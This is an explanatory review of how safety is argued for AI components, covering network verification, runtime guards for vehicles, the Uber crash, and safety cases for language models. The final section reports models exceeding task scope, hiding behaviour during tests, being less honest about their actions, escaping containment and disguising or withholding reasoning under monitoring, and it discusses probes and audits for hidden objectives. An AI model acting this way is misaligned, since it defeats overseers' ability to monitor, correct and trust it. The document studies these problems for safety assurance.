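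Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on control, verification and monitoring during operation, published between 2014 and 2024. Safety was the most common guarantee, but it often held only if the system started in a suitable state. The papers tended to describe assumptions about sensing and perception too vaguely and rarely stated assumptions about neural networks. An unstated assumption may be true, but an assessor can't check it, and nobody will know to reconsider it when conditions change. Li and colleagues ask researchers to state the starting conditions, describe and test the limits of sensors and perception, and specify precisely what they assume about a network.

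#### The input set

The small example shows that a proof applies only to the chosen range of inputs, here *x* from −1 to 1. If the sensor sometimes delivers 1.7, then *y* is 1.7 and exceeds the limit of 1.5, even though the proof is correct. Engineers can prove the property for a wider range, if it holds there and the verifier can handle that range, or add a check that detects inputs outside the proven range during operation.

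With ACAS Xu, engineers can compare the input ranges with the distances and speeds at which aircraft actually fly. This comparison is much harder for the sentence filters, networks that decide, for example, whether a message asks a chatbot for medical advice. Another model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The researchers generated rewordings of a sentence and drew the smallest box that contained all their lists. The verifier α,β-CROWN then checked whether the filter gives the same answer throughout the box, and it refuted 60% of the properties. Some of the counterexamples may be harmless, because many points in the box may not correspond to any sentence. Even where the proof succeeded, a user could still write a rewording that falls outside the box.

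#### The property

A proved property may also be too weak to rule out the hazard. The ACAS Xu properties concern one recommendation at a time, but a collision depends on a sequence of recommendations and on how both aircraft move between them. A network could also satisfy all ten properties and still give poor advice in situations they don't cover.

Verifiers can address the first problem by analysing a network together with a model of the vehicle it controls. They compute every state the vehicle could reach after one step, then after two, and so on. CORA can do this for a car that must keep a safe distance over some period. The resulting proof is much closer to a safety claim, but it also depends on the model of the car's brakes and tyres being right.

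### Robustness is not correct perception

Most of the image problems in the competition are about robustness. The verifier takes a test image and tries to prove that the network's answer stays the same for every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than some small amount. This property is popular because people can state it without defining what a dog or a pedestrian looks like. However, proving robustness does not show whether the network recognises what is in front of it, which is the most important question for safety.

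The two vision transformers classify only 60% and 62% of ordinary test images correctly, yet in 2025 α,β-CROWN proved 125 of 200 robustness properties for them, allowing every pixel to change by one step in 255. Both results can hold because robustness means that the answer stays the same near a particular image. A network can be robust around one photograph of a dog and misclassify the next as a frog. If the network misclassifies the original image, a proof of robustness only guarantees that it will also misclassify all the others near it.

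As with Lipschitz bounds on pixels, the permitted changes are tiny compared with those a camera encounters. *Science of Safe AI* criticises robustness research for concentrating on small mathematical perturbations, while those that occur in practice come from rain, fog and alterations to the scene.

Some researchers have tried to verify networks against more realistic changes to their input. The MetaRoom problems test whether a network still recognises an object when a robot's camera moves or turns slightly indoors. The researchers used a detailed three-dimensional map to work out how far each pixel could change. α,β-CROWN proved 94 of the 100 properties in 2025 and refuted five. But the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

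Another approach is to define the images with a generator network. In one set of problems, the generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats both as a single network with five inputs and checks that the estimate stays close to the input distance. This property is about perception, since it compares the network's answer with the truth. α,β-CROWN proved it in nine of 21 cases and refuted it in the other 12. The guarantee covers only images the generator can produce, and engineers would need separate evidence that a real camera on a wet night produces something similar.

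### Whether testing is the only alternative

In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) sharply distinguishes traditional systems, which are trusted because their properties can be proved, from AI systems, which he calls "opaque, empirical, and unpredictable". Safety-critical tasks need failure rates of around one in a hundred million hours, which he considers currently impossible with AI components. If this distinction had no exceptions, testing would be the only way to validate a neural network, and no feasible amount of testing can demonstrate such a low failure rate.

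ACAS Xu is an exception. Its networks are as opaque as any others of their size, but engineers have proved that they have certain properties for every input in a stated range, which makes them predictable in those respects. Other examples include networks contributed by Collins Aerospace that predict how long an aircraft part will last. Some of the properties specified for them require the prediction to move in the right direction as sensor readings change, and others require it to stay within an expected range under given conditions. Another set of problems covers the stability of a controller for a small drone. The controller's network has only 275 weights, and in 2025 α,β-CROWN proved 68 of the 80 claims about it and refuted the other 12.

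These proofs alone don't establish Sifakis's failure rate, because sensors and computers can also fail. But they give engineers grounds for the prior confidence *p* that strengthens a clean test record. The remaining doubt is about the verifier, the property and the assumptions, all of which assessors can examine.

His contrast holds up much better for perception. *Science of Safe AI* argues that formal verification falls short because it scales badly and often cannot handle properties that concern meaning, which usually have no mathematical form. Engineers have made progress on scaling. Checks on ACAS Xu that once took days now take at most two minutes, and the competition's networks have grown to thousands of times the size. But faster tools don't provide a mathematical definition of "recognise every pedestrian", so verifiers still cannot check that requirement.

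## Limiting a learned component from outside

If engineers cannot verify a network, they can still build a safe system around it by adding a runtime guard, a separate component that checks the network's actions during use and overrides unsafe ones. This is easier than proof in one respect because, as Bloomfield and Rushby explain, the guard only has to check that a property holds in the circumstances that actually arise.

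### How a guarded system works

Bloomfield and Rushby divide a system that acts in the world into two parts. The perception part turns sensor readings into a world model, which for a car describes the road and everyone on it. The action part uses the world model to decide what to do. A guard on the actions works as follows:

1. The learned component proposes an action, such as accelerating.
2. A monitor calculates whether the action would keep the system inside a safety envelope, the set of states from which a backup controller could still prevent harm.
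3. If it would, the action goes ahead.
4. If it would not, the backup controller takes over until the system is safely inside the envelope again.

Engineers build the monitor and the backup by conventional methods and keep both simple enough to examine thoroughly.

The monitor's envelope has to be smaller than the region where the system is allowed to be, because the backup needs time and distance to correct the system's course. Suppose a drone that must stay inside a block of airspace is flying towards the boundary at 20 metres per second. If the backup needs one second to take control and another 50 metres to turn the drone round, the monitor has to trigger it at least 70 metres before the boundary.

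The safety case makes its main claims about the guard:

- A system that stays inside the envelope does not cause the hazard.
- The monitor detects every action that would leave the envelope, and does so in time.
- The backup can keep the system safe from any state in the envelope.
- No fault in the learned component can disable the guard or block its commands.

The safety case no longer has to claim that the network's training data were complete, that its proposals are sound or that anyone can explain them. Updates are also easier to handle, because the argument for the guard still holds if developers retrain the network without changing the guard. However, the new network may trigger the guard more often, which matters if interventions carry their own risks.

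Bloomfield and Rushby warn that checking a learned component's actions and taking over from it both add complexity and can introduce new hazards, so the guard needs a hazard analysis too. They note that some industry guidelines endorse the approach, including F3269-17 for unmanned aircraft.

### A guard for following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, propose a set of driving rules that a guard could enforce. The three worked at Mobileye, which develops driving technology, and they call the rules Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The rules turn common-sense duties, such as not hitting someone from behind, into formulas that apply whatever software drives the car. The minimum gap to the car in front is

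*d* = *u*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*u* + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*) − *v*²/(2*B*),

or zero if the result is negative. Here *u* is the speed of the rear car, *v* is the speed of the front car, and ρ is the rear car's reaction time. The rear car accelerates by at most *a* during that time and then brakes by at least *b*. The front car brakes by at most *B*.

The formula describes the worst case these limits allow. The front car brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car speeds up throughout its reaction time and then brakes as gently as the rule permits. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, *a* = 2 m/s², *b* = 4 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s².

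| Term | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| *u*ρ | What the rear car covers at its original speed while reacting | 20 × 0.5 = 10 m |
| ½*a*ρ² | The extra distance from speeding up while reacting | ½ × 2 × 0.25 = 0.25 m |
| (*u* + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*) | The rear car's braking distance from its new speed of 21 m/s | 441/8 = 55.125 m |
| *v*²/(2*B*) | The front car's braking distance, which the formula subtracts | 400/16 = 25 m |

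The minimum gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.375 metres, or about two seconds of driving.

When the gap becomes too small, the rule lets the rear car accelerate by no more than *a* during its reaction time. The car must then brake by at least *b* until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and it must not set off again while the gap is unsafe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which does this never hits the car in front. A collision can happen only after the gap has become unsafe, and the required response always either restores a safe gap or stops the car before contact. With several cars nearby, the guard can calculate an acceleration limit for each one and apply the strictest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study in formal verification, states safety theorems for these distance rules, both for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars travelling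 towards each other.

The guarantee depends on the chosen limits. Most of the 40.4 metres comes from assuming that the front car can brake twice as hard as the rear car has to. If both braked at 8 m/s², a gap of 12.8 metres would be enough. If the front car could brake at 10 m/s², the minimum would rise to 45.4 metres, and a car following at 40.4 metres might hit the one in front. Treating the front car as stationary would avoid relying on *B*, but the rear car would then need 65.4 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that normal traffic could not flow under such a rule, and they want regulators to set the values. The formula makes the trade-off between safety and usefulness explicit but does not determine how much risk is acceptable.

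RSS also does not guarantee that a car will avoid every collision. A car with others on all sides cannot stop one of them from hitting it, so the rules are meant only to ensure that the car never causes an accident. For example, if a pedestrian steps out against a red light when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible under RSS. That collision would still have to count as harm in a safety case.

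### Guards that depend on learned perception

The following-distance formula needs the speed of the car ahead and the distance to it. Suppose the perception system reports that the car ahead is travelling at 20 m/s when it has slowed to 10 m/s. The guard will apply the formula correctly but accept a gap of 40.4 metres, when the true minimum is 59.1 metres. More generally, *Science of Safe AI* notes that monitoring during operation is limited because nobody has the true answer at that moment to compare with the system's. Li and colleagues found that assumptions about sensing and perception, on which this kind of guard most depends, are often vague.

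Bloomfield and Rushby therefore distinguish two classes of guarded system. An "assuredly guarded" system has a guard that uses no machine learning, even to sense the world, so engineers can assure the whole guard by conventional methods. The drone in its block of airspace is an example, because a conventional navigation system can supply its position. Many robots can work inside similar "virtual cages".

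An "unassuredly guarded" system has a guard that itself relies on AI or machine learning, usually for perception. A self-driving car usually falls into this category if its guard has to account for pedestrians, cyclists, traffic signs and road layout. Engineers may be able to prove that such a guard applies its rules correctly, but the proof doesn't show that the guard's world model is right.

#### The 2018 Uber crash

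The Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, kept changing its classification of her as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's records.

The software used an object's classification and earlier positions to predict its path. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and it treated unknown objects, labelled "other", as stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded that object's earlier positions.

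| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary, not in the car's way |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's way |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's way |
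| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design made no allowance for jaywalkers. It predicted paths for her, but none crossed the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact.

A sound braking rule could not have corrected this. Uber's car did not use the RSS formula, but applying it to the crash shows why. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 20 m/s and was about 74 metres from where it hit her. With the same limits as before, the formula requires a gap of about 65 metres to a stationary obstacle in the lane. A guard that correctly predicted she would be in the lane would have triggered braking about 3.5 seconds before impact, in time to stop. The same guard would not have triggered braking if it had used the car's actual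 world model.

The car's other protections also failed. When the software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it worried about false alarms. By then, the hardest braking the software allowed could no longer prevent the collision. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard merely to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The human operator was the last protection, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

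Volvo had built the car with its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. It braked only 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, but slowing the car gave her time to get clear. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse. The results still suggest that a simple guard with its own sensors can prevent harm when the main system's world model is wrong.

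Uber later changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when reclassifying it, and to brake hard even when braking could only soften an impact. Fortune (2019) reported Uber's claim that the new software would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact. This is weak evidence about how the software would handle unfamiliar situations, because Uber's engineers already knew about this crash.

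### Reducing the dependence on perception

#### Narrower operating domains

Restricting where a system operates helps only if the restriction removes the hazard. Uber limited its test cars to mapped routes, speeds of up to 45 mph and most kinds of weather, and its fleet had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times. None of this kept people from walking across the road. A dedicated track for a shuttle bus removes that hazard by keeping pedestrians off the route.

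Bloomfield and Rushby suggest dividing the operating domain into "micro-ODDs", narrow sets of conditions that each have a simple guard. In traffic, the guard might combine a forward-looking radar with emergency braking. On a highway, it might use cameras, interpreted without machine learning, to look further ahead and slow down earlier. A separate detector would select the right guard for the conditions. This could make interventions gentler and false alarms rarer, but engineers would also have to assure the detector. Bloomfield and Rushby think the detector's task may be simple enough to make this possible, but they report no results for the proposed design.

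#### Independent sensors

If two systems each fail in one situation in 10,000, and their failures are independent, both will fail together in one situation in 100 million. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a version of this argument that does not require full independence. They propose three perception systems, built on different technologies, that decide by majority vote whether a situation is dangerous. Let *p* be an upper bound on both the probability that any one system misses a danger and the probability that it reports a false one. Let *c* be a number such that any two systems make the same kind of error together with a probability of at most *cp*². The vote is wrong only if at least two systems are wrong. There are three pairs and two kinds of error, so the probability of a wrong vote is at most 6*cp*².

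If *c* = 1, the vote can meet a target of one error in a billion hours even if each system makes each kind of error as often as once in about 77,000 hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that developers could test each system separately on around 100,000 hours of driving instead of a billion.

The saving depends entirely on *c*, which they argue is small but do not measure. They point out that radar works well in bad weather but can react to irrelevant metal objects, while cameras have the opposite weakness. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, but cameras tend to miss objects in fog and lidar tends to report objects that aren't there. These differences are good reasons to expect some independence between their failures. But if two systems always failed together, *c* would be 1/*p* and the limit would be 6*p*, so the vote would achieve nothing.

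Shared difficulties can undo most of the benefit of using two systems, even when the systems are quite different. Suppose one situation in 10,000 is so confusing that each system has a 50% chance of failing in it, and these situations account for half of each system's failures. Each system then fails in one situation in 10,000 overall. Both fail in a quarter of the confusing situations, so they fail together in about one situation in 40,000. That is 2,500 times the rate obtained by multiplying their individual failure rates.

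Testers could find this particular overlap because joint failures would be fairly common. But to show that joint failures are as rare as one in 100 million, they would need hundreds of millions of test situations, and the multiplication was supposed to make that much testing unnecessary. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that diverse systems are generally more reliable than single ones, but they call the multiplication argument "naive" because nobody can feasibly validate independence and there is no strong reason to expect it. All the systems may fail together on scenes that are hard to interpret, such as the Cruise accident.

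Multiplying the two systems' failure probabilities is easier to justify when one system is a guard that may contain no faults. Suppose a learned component proposes a dangerous action in one situation in 10,000, and engineers are 99.9% confident that the guard is faultless. A faultless guard stops every dangerous action, however confusing the situation, so the combined system can fail only if the guard has a fault. Even if a faulty guard never worked when needed, the probability of failure in any one situation would be 1/10,000 × 1/1,000, or one in ten million. The engineers need good grounds for the 99.9%, which has to cover the guard's sensors too. They could plausibly have such grounds for a drone's boundary check, but not for a guard that relies on learned perception.

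#### Layered protection

Nuclear power plants usually have several layers of protection. A control system runs the plant efficiently, and a limitation system intervenes if the plant starts to leave its normal range. If that intervention fails, a shutdown system stops the reactor. The safety case depends on the shutdown system, which engineers assure to the highest standard. The limitation system is useful mainly because it reduces the number of emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

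Bloomfield and Rushby propose a similar arrangement for cars, with a learned driving system, a second learned system concerned only with safety, and conventional emergency braking. Suppose the driving system classifies an object in the road as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. Without the safety system, the emergency brake would later detect an obstruction and stop the car abruptly. The safety system could treat the object as an obstruction well before then and change lanes. The safety system needs only modest assurance, because its only role in the safety case is to make emergency braking rare enough to tolerate.

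The layers give less protection if they share a world model. If the perception system misses a pedestrian, neither learned system accounts for the pedestrian, and only the emergency brake can prevent a collision. If the safety system has a separate world model instead, the two models may disagree, and either could be wrong.

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to combine diverse sensors in a single world model that constantly predicts what the sensors will report next. A large prediction error signals that something is wrong. If a vehicle ahead suddenly disappears, for instance, the system can infer that another vehicle may be hiding it and slow down. But this check misses objects that the sensors never detect. If they never detect white trucks against clouds, the model will contain no such trucks and will correctly predict that the sensors won't report any.

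### What guards cost

A cautious guard raises false alarms. If it raises one every 100 hours and a real emergency occurs every 10,000 hours, about 99% of its interventions will be unnecessary. Developers are then under pressure to delay the guard or switch it off, which can be dangerous, as Uber's one-second delay showed.

Unnecessary braking is also dangerous. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues count a false detection as a safety problem if it makes a fast-moving car brake hard with another car behind it. According to the NTSB, Uber's test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. These figures show how exposed a test car is to rear-end collisions, but not that sudden braking caused any of them.

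Simple guards also leave many hazards uncovered. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US study that sorted 5.9 million crashes involving human drivers into 37 categories, many more than a system for preventing forward collisions could address. In tests by the American Automobile Association, existing emergency braking systems gave some protection against rear-end collisions but none against side-on collisions at intersections. Bloomfield and Rushby reported in 2024 that the US regulator had recently finalised a rule requiring emergency braking, to a higher standard, on all passenger cars and light trucks by September 2029. They also consider the more hopeful view that a guard acting at the last second may not need information about how an emergency arose. There are only a few possible responses, essentially braking and swerving, though the guard would still have to select the right one every time.

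Stopping is not always safe. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency services. A car that stops in front of a fire engine satisfies a rule about following distance but puts people at risk.

Standards have no common definition of the safe state that a guard should preserve. *Science of Safe AI*, a 2025 workshop report, lists separate efforts for different fields, including UL 4600 for autonomous driving, a 2024 ISO/IEC report on functional safety and AI, and a roadmap from the US Federal Aviation Administration. The workshop's participants agreed that what counts as safe depends on the context. They noted that designers currently emphasise safe defaults and fail-safe modes, but left open how a system should degrade gracefully when something fails.

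Some tasks have no safe default. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its backup must be able to fly and land it, which makes the backup itself a complex critical system. The network that predicts when a patient can come off a ventilator is a harder case, because removing the tube too early and leaving it in too long can both cause harm. A guard could block a recommendation to remove the tube when the patient's blood oxygen is below a fixed limit. But for patients who pass that check, neither removing the tube nor leaving it in is safe enough to serve as the fallback, so doctors still need evidence that the network's prediction is right.

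## Safety cases for large language models

Engineers could prove properties of the ACAS Xu networks because every input was a physical quantity and some situations had clearly wrong answers. A general-purpose language model provides no similar basis for such proofs. People use the same model to summarise contracts, discuss symptoms and write software. Developers also run models as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves using tools such as a web browser.

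Nobody has a complete specification for a large language model, and even a narrow assignment leaves room for dangerous behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on simulated cybersecurity tasks to test whether it would attack targets outside its assignment. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, it completed a simulated attack on such targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate fell substantially when AISI told the model that anything not listed was out of scope. However, the model often acknowledged the scope in its reasoning before exceeding it, so vague instructions were not the whole problem.

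The operating domain is also open. A car company can keep its cars out of the snow, but a language model accepts any text, including text from hostile users. An agent also reads web pages and files that strangers wrote.

Other sources of confidence help less with large language models than with cars and aircraft. These models are far bigger than the networks that verifiers can handle, and no one has a formal definition of harmful advice that a verifier could use. No readable model performs nearly as well on text as the large networks do. A guard can block an agent's access to a payment system, but it can't check whether a paragraph about drug interactions is right.

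That leaves testing, but a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test, and a longer test does not fix this. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. The term need not imply that the model has a mind that knows it is being tested, only that features common in tests and rare in ordinary use change its output. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

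### Two models with the same test record

In the position paper *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), who work at the company Lexsi Labs, build a general argument on this difficulty. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks and argue that governments increasingly want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, meaning goals acquired in training that affect its behaviour only in some circumstances. Developers mostly respond with behavioural evidence from tests and from red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. But if a property stays hidden during evaluation, the results are the same as for a model that never had it.

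Bayes' rule makes the point exact. Let *H* be the hypothesis that the model has a hidden objective and conceals it in every test. After the tests,

odds of *H* = (odds of *H* beforehand) × P(record | *H*) / P(record | not *H*).

If both models would produce the same record, the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change, however many more tests are run.

This argument holds completely only for a model that recognises every test. Suppose the model recognises each test with probability *q*, independently of the others, and misbehaves half the time when it doesn't. Its probability of passing 100 tests is then (1 − (1 − *q*)/2)¹⁰⁰. With *q* = 0.9 that is about 0.6%, so an assessor who initially put the probability of a hidden objective at 10% should lower it to less than 0.1%. With *q* = 0.999 it is 95%, and the assessor should lower the estimate only to 9.6%.

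So "cannot verify" is too strong for a model that often misses the signs of a test. But the assessor doesn't know *q* and can't learn it from clean results. The tests may also not be independent, since tests in one suite tend to look alike and a model that recognises one may well recognise the rest.

Seth and Sankarapu limit their conclusion to claims that a model lacks some serious hidden property. They think behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as that demographic bias is below a limit, that the model is robust to specified changes, or that it has a capability. A capability is easy to establish because testers only need to see the model complete the task.

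Tests can also still find serious faults in the newest models. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to proceed without asking permission. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems on both failings. The model's evaluation awareness, if it had any, did not hide these failings, but a pass on the same tests would have been much weaker evidence than the failure was.

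Two models that behave identically in every test but differently elsewhere must differ internally, and outside evaluators can rarely examine a model's internals. Seth and Sankarapu use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access a claim requires and the access evaluators get. They acknowledge that their measure of this gap depends partly on judgement, because they had to decide what access an independent evaluator could ordinarily expect. They want developers to extend their voluntary arrangements with evaluators to include examining internal computations, though they don't think current methods could close the gap on their own.

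### Looking inside the network

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Mechanistic interpretability studies the model's internal computations to find out how they produce its output, whereas feature attribution identifies only which parts of the input mattered.

#### Linear probes

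A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a language model's activations. Researchers collect activations *h* from examples with and without the property, then fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score *w*·*h* + *b* is high for one group and low for the other. Fitting the probe does not change the language model.

Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes separated honest responses from strategically deceptive ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.96 to 0.999. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless responses, the probes caught 95–99% of the deceptive ones.

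These figures are impressive for a monitor, but when deception is rare, false alarms are a problem, as they are for runtime guards. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, only about one alarm in a hundred will be real. That could be tolerable if an alarm only triggers a second check, but much less so if it stops the agent.

The harder problem is that researchers can measure the probe's error rate only on responses they already know to be deceptive, which usually come from situations they set up. Other forms of concealment might leave a different trace, or none that the probe can detect. Explanation methods tested on planted shortcuts had the same weakness.

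Probes can also locate a failure that output alone would not explain. Seth and Sankarapu describe work on reasoning models that found a "refusal cliff", in which a signal associated with refusing a harmful request fell sharply partway through the reasoning, before the model began its answer. This suggests that the model had represented the request as one to refuse, although a tester who saw only the harmful answer might conclude that it never had. Developers would then need to repair the loss of that signal rather than a failure to recognise the request as harmful.

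#### Activation patching

A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Researchers test whether the model uses it with activation patching. They run the model on two inputs, copy selected activations from one run into the other, and measure how much the output changes.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 XL factual statements whose last word it could supply, such as the city where a landmark stands, and added noise to the subject's name. The noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activations of a single token at a single layer recovered 8.7 of those points.

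Activation patching is an intervention, so it supports a causal claim in a way that a saliency map cannot. That claim is limited to the activations patched and the prompts tested. Patching can also put the network into a state that never occurs in ordinary use, as removing pixels from a photograph can, and the result is then weak evidence of how the network normally operates.

#### Sparse autoencoders

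To learn everything a model represents, and not only the properties they thought to probe for, researchers need a way to list its features. Reading one neuron at a time does not work well because a network can represent more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. For example, three features can share two neurons if their directions are 120° apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, the readings for the other two are −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero. This works as long as few features are active together, but each neuron responds to several unrelated features.

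A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this. It turns the activations *h* into a much longer list *z* in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds *h* from *z*. A common version minimises

‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + λ Σ|*zᵢ*|, with *z* = ReLU(*Eh* + *b*),

where training sets the matrices *E* and *D* and the constants *b*. The second term pushes most entries to zero. Ideally each remaining entry stands for one thing that people can name, such as a language or a kind of coding error.

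In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of the compute. The autoencoder had therefore missed information that GPT-4 uses to predict text. Nobody could say what that information was, and it might include a hidden objective.

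#### Doubts about full reverse-engineering

Several results have made it look unlikely that researchers can decompile a language model into something readable, as some once hoped. Seth and Sankarapu cite studies in which sparse autoencoders did worse than plain linear probes on practical tasks, and one in which they did no better than random baselines. In other studies, the features were unreliable for steering a model's behaviour, or automatically labelled features were poor at detecting deception.

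Seth and Sankarapu describe a shift at Google DeepMind from ambitious reverse-engineering towards methods that solve specific practical problems. They count Anthropic as the main exception. The failure of one tool does not prove that the larger project is impossible, and a survey of open problems by 29 researchers treats the obstacles as potentially solvable, but a safety case written today can't rely on methods that don't work yet.

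#### Searching for a planted objective

The most relevant experiment for safety cases is an audit of a model with a deliberately planted objective. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it had learned that automatic graders reward, even where this made its answers worse. Four teams who did not know this then investigated the model. The three that could examine its weights and training data identified the objective, while the fourth, which could only send it prompts, did not.

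Seth and Sankarapu cite this as a success for interpretability. It is evidence that more access helps, but the successful teams had the training data as well as the interpretability tools, so comparing them with the fourth team doesn't show which made the difference. Three successes out of three are also compatible with a true success rate of under 40%. The organisers had trained the objective into the model using documents that the teams could search. An objective that emerged unplanned from ordinary training might have left no such documents.

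#### What internal evidence can support now

Internal evidence can already support the claim that a model has a particular defect, once developers have confirmed the defect by intervening and seeing the behaviour change. It can also support the use of a monitor, if the safety case states the monitor's error rates and the kinds of misbehaviour on which developers measured them. Comparing activations before and after a stage of training can show that the stage altered a known signal, such as the one for refusal.

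None of this establishes that a model lacks hidden objectives. A search that finds none is some evidence of their absence if the same method has found planted objectives in similar models, because the two models in the Bayesian argument would then have different records. The strength of that evidence depends on how closely the planted objectives resemble the ones people fear, and there have been few such trials so far.

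### The model's own reasoning as evidence

Many language models write a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike a post-hoc explanation, this text feeds into the answer, because the model generates each token from the ones before it. But it may be an incomplete explanation of an otherwise opaque network, because the model also computes within its layers and may never write down what happens there.

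In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic measured how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something important. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, and looked at the cases in which the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the rest, a reader of the reasoning would have thought the model reached its answer some other way.

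A hint can change a model's answer without any intermediate steps, which makes it a hard case for chain-of-thought evidence. A plan with many steps is harder to carry out without writing some of them down. Safety engineers also need only enough in the text for a monitor, usually another model, to notice that something is wrong, rather than a complete account of the reasoning. Researchers call this property monitorability. A chain of thought can be unfaithful in many details and still reveal an attempt at sabotage.

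Investigators have found transcripts of models' reasoning useful. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026), OpenAI's agents escaped their containment more than once in 2026, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led an outside inquiry into one case, wrote that the inquiry would have been much harder without the transcripts of the agents' reasoning.

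#### The fall in monitorability

This evidence is getting weaker. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, describes tests of monitorability under ordinary and adversarial conditions. OpenAI found that monitorability had fallen substantially compared with earlier models.

One set of tests, with more than 13,000 tasks, measured controllability, which is how often a model can alter its chain of thought when instructed to. OpenAI counts a high figure as undesirable. Financial Express gives the results for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

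| Model | Followed instructions to alter its reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

These figures measure Astra's ability to disguise its reasoning when asked, and don't show that it does so unasked. More worryingly, in some tests, just telling Astra that someone was monitoring its reasoning made it write much less. Some of its successful simulated attacks contained only actions and no reasoning text, so a monitor that relied on the text would have had nothing to read.

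OpenAI also reported that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra produced about half as many flags for serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. But if the flags depended partly on what the models wrote in their reasoning, some of the apparent improvement could come from misalignment being harder to detect in Astra. Evidence about monitorability therefore affects how much the other results can be relied on.

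People disagree about the cause. According to Infobae, the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI built Astra partly with a technique that makes a model more capable but hides its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report confused but gave no details. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-authored a 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes.

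In November 2026 OpenAI published research on what drives the change. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) used controllability and how well a model reasons without a chain of thought as indirect measures of monitorability. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its steps need not reveal them. Models that were better at predicting text in their initial training reasoned better without writing, as did models with certain changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text from other models could both increase controllability.

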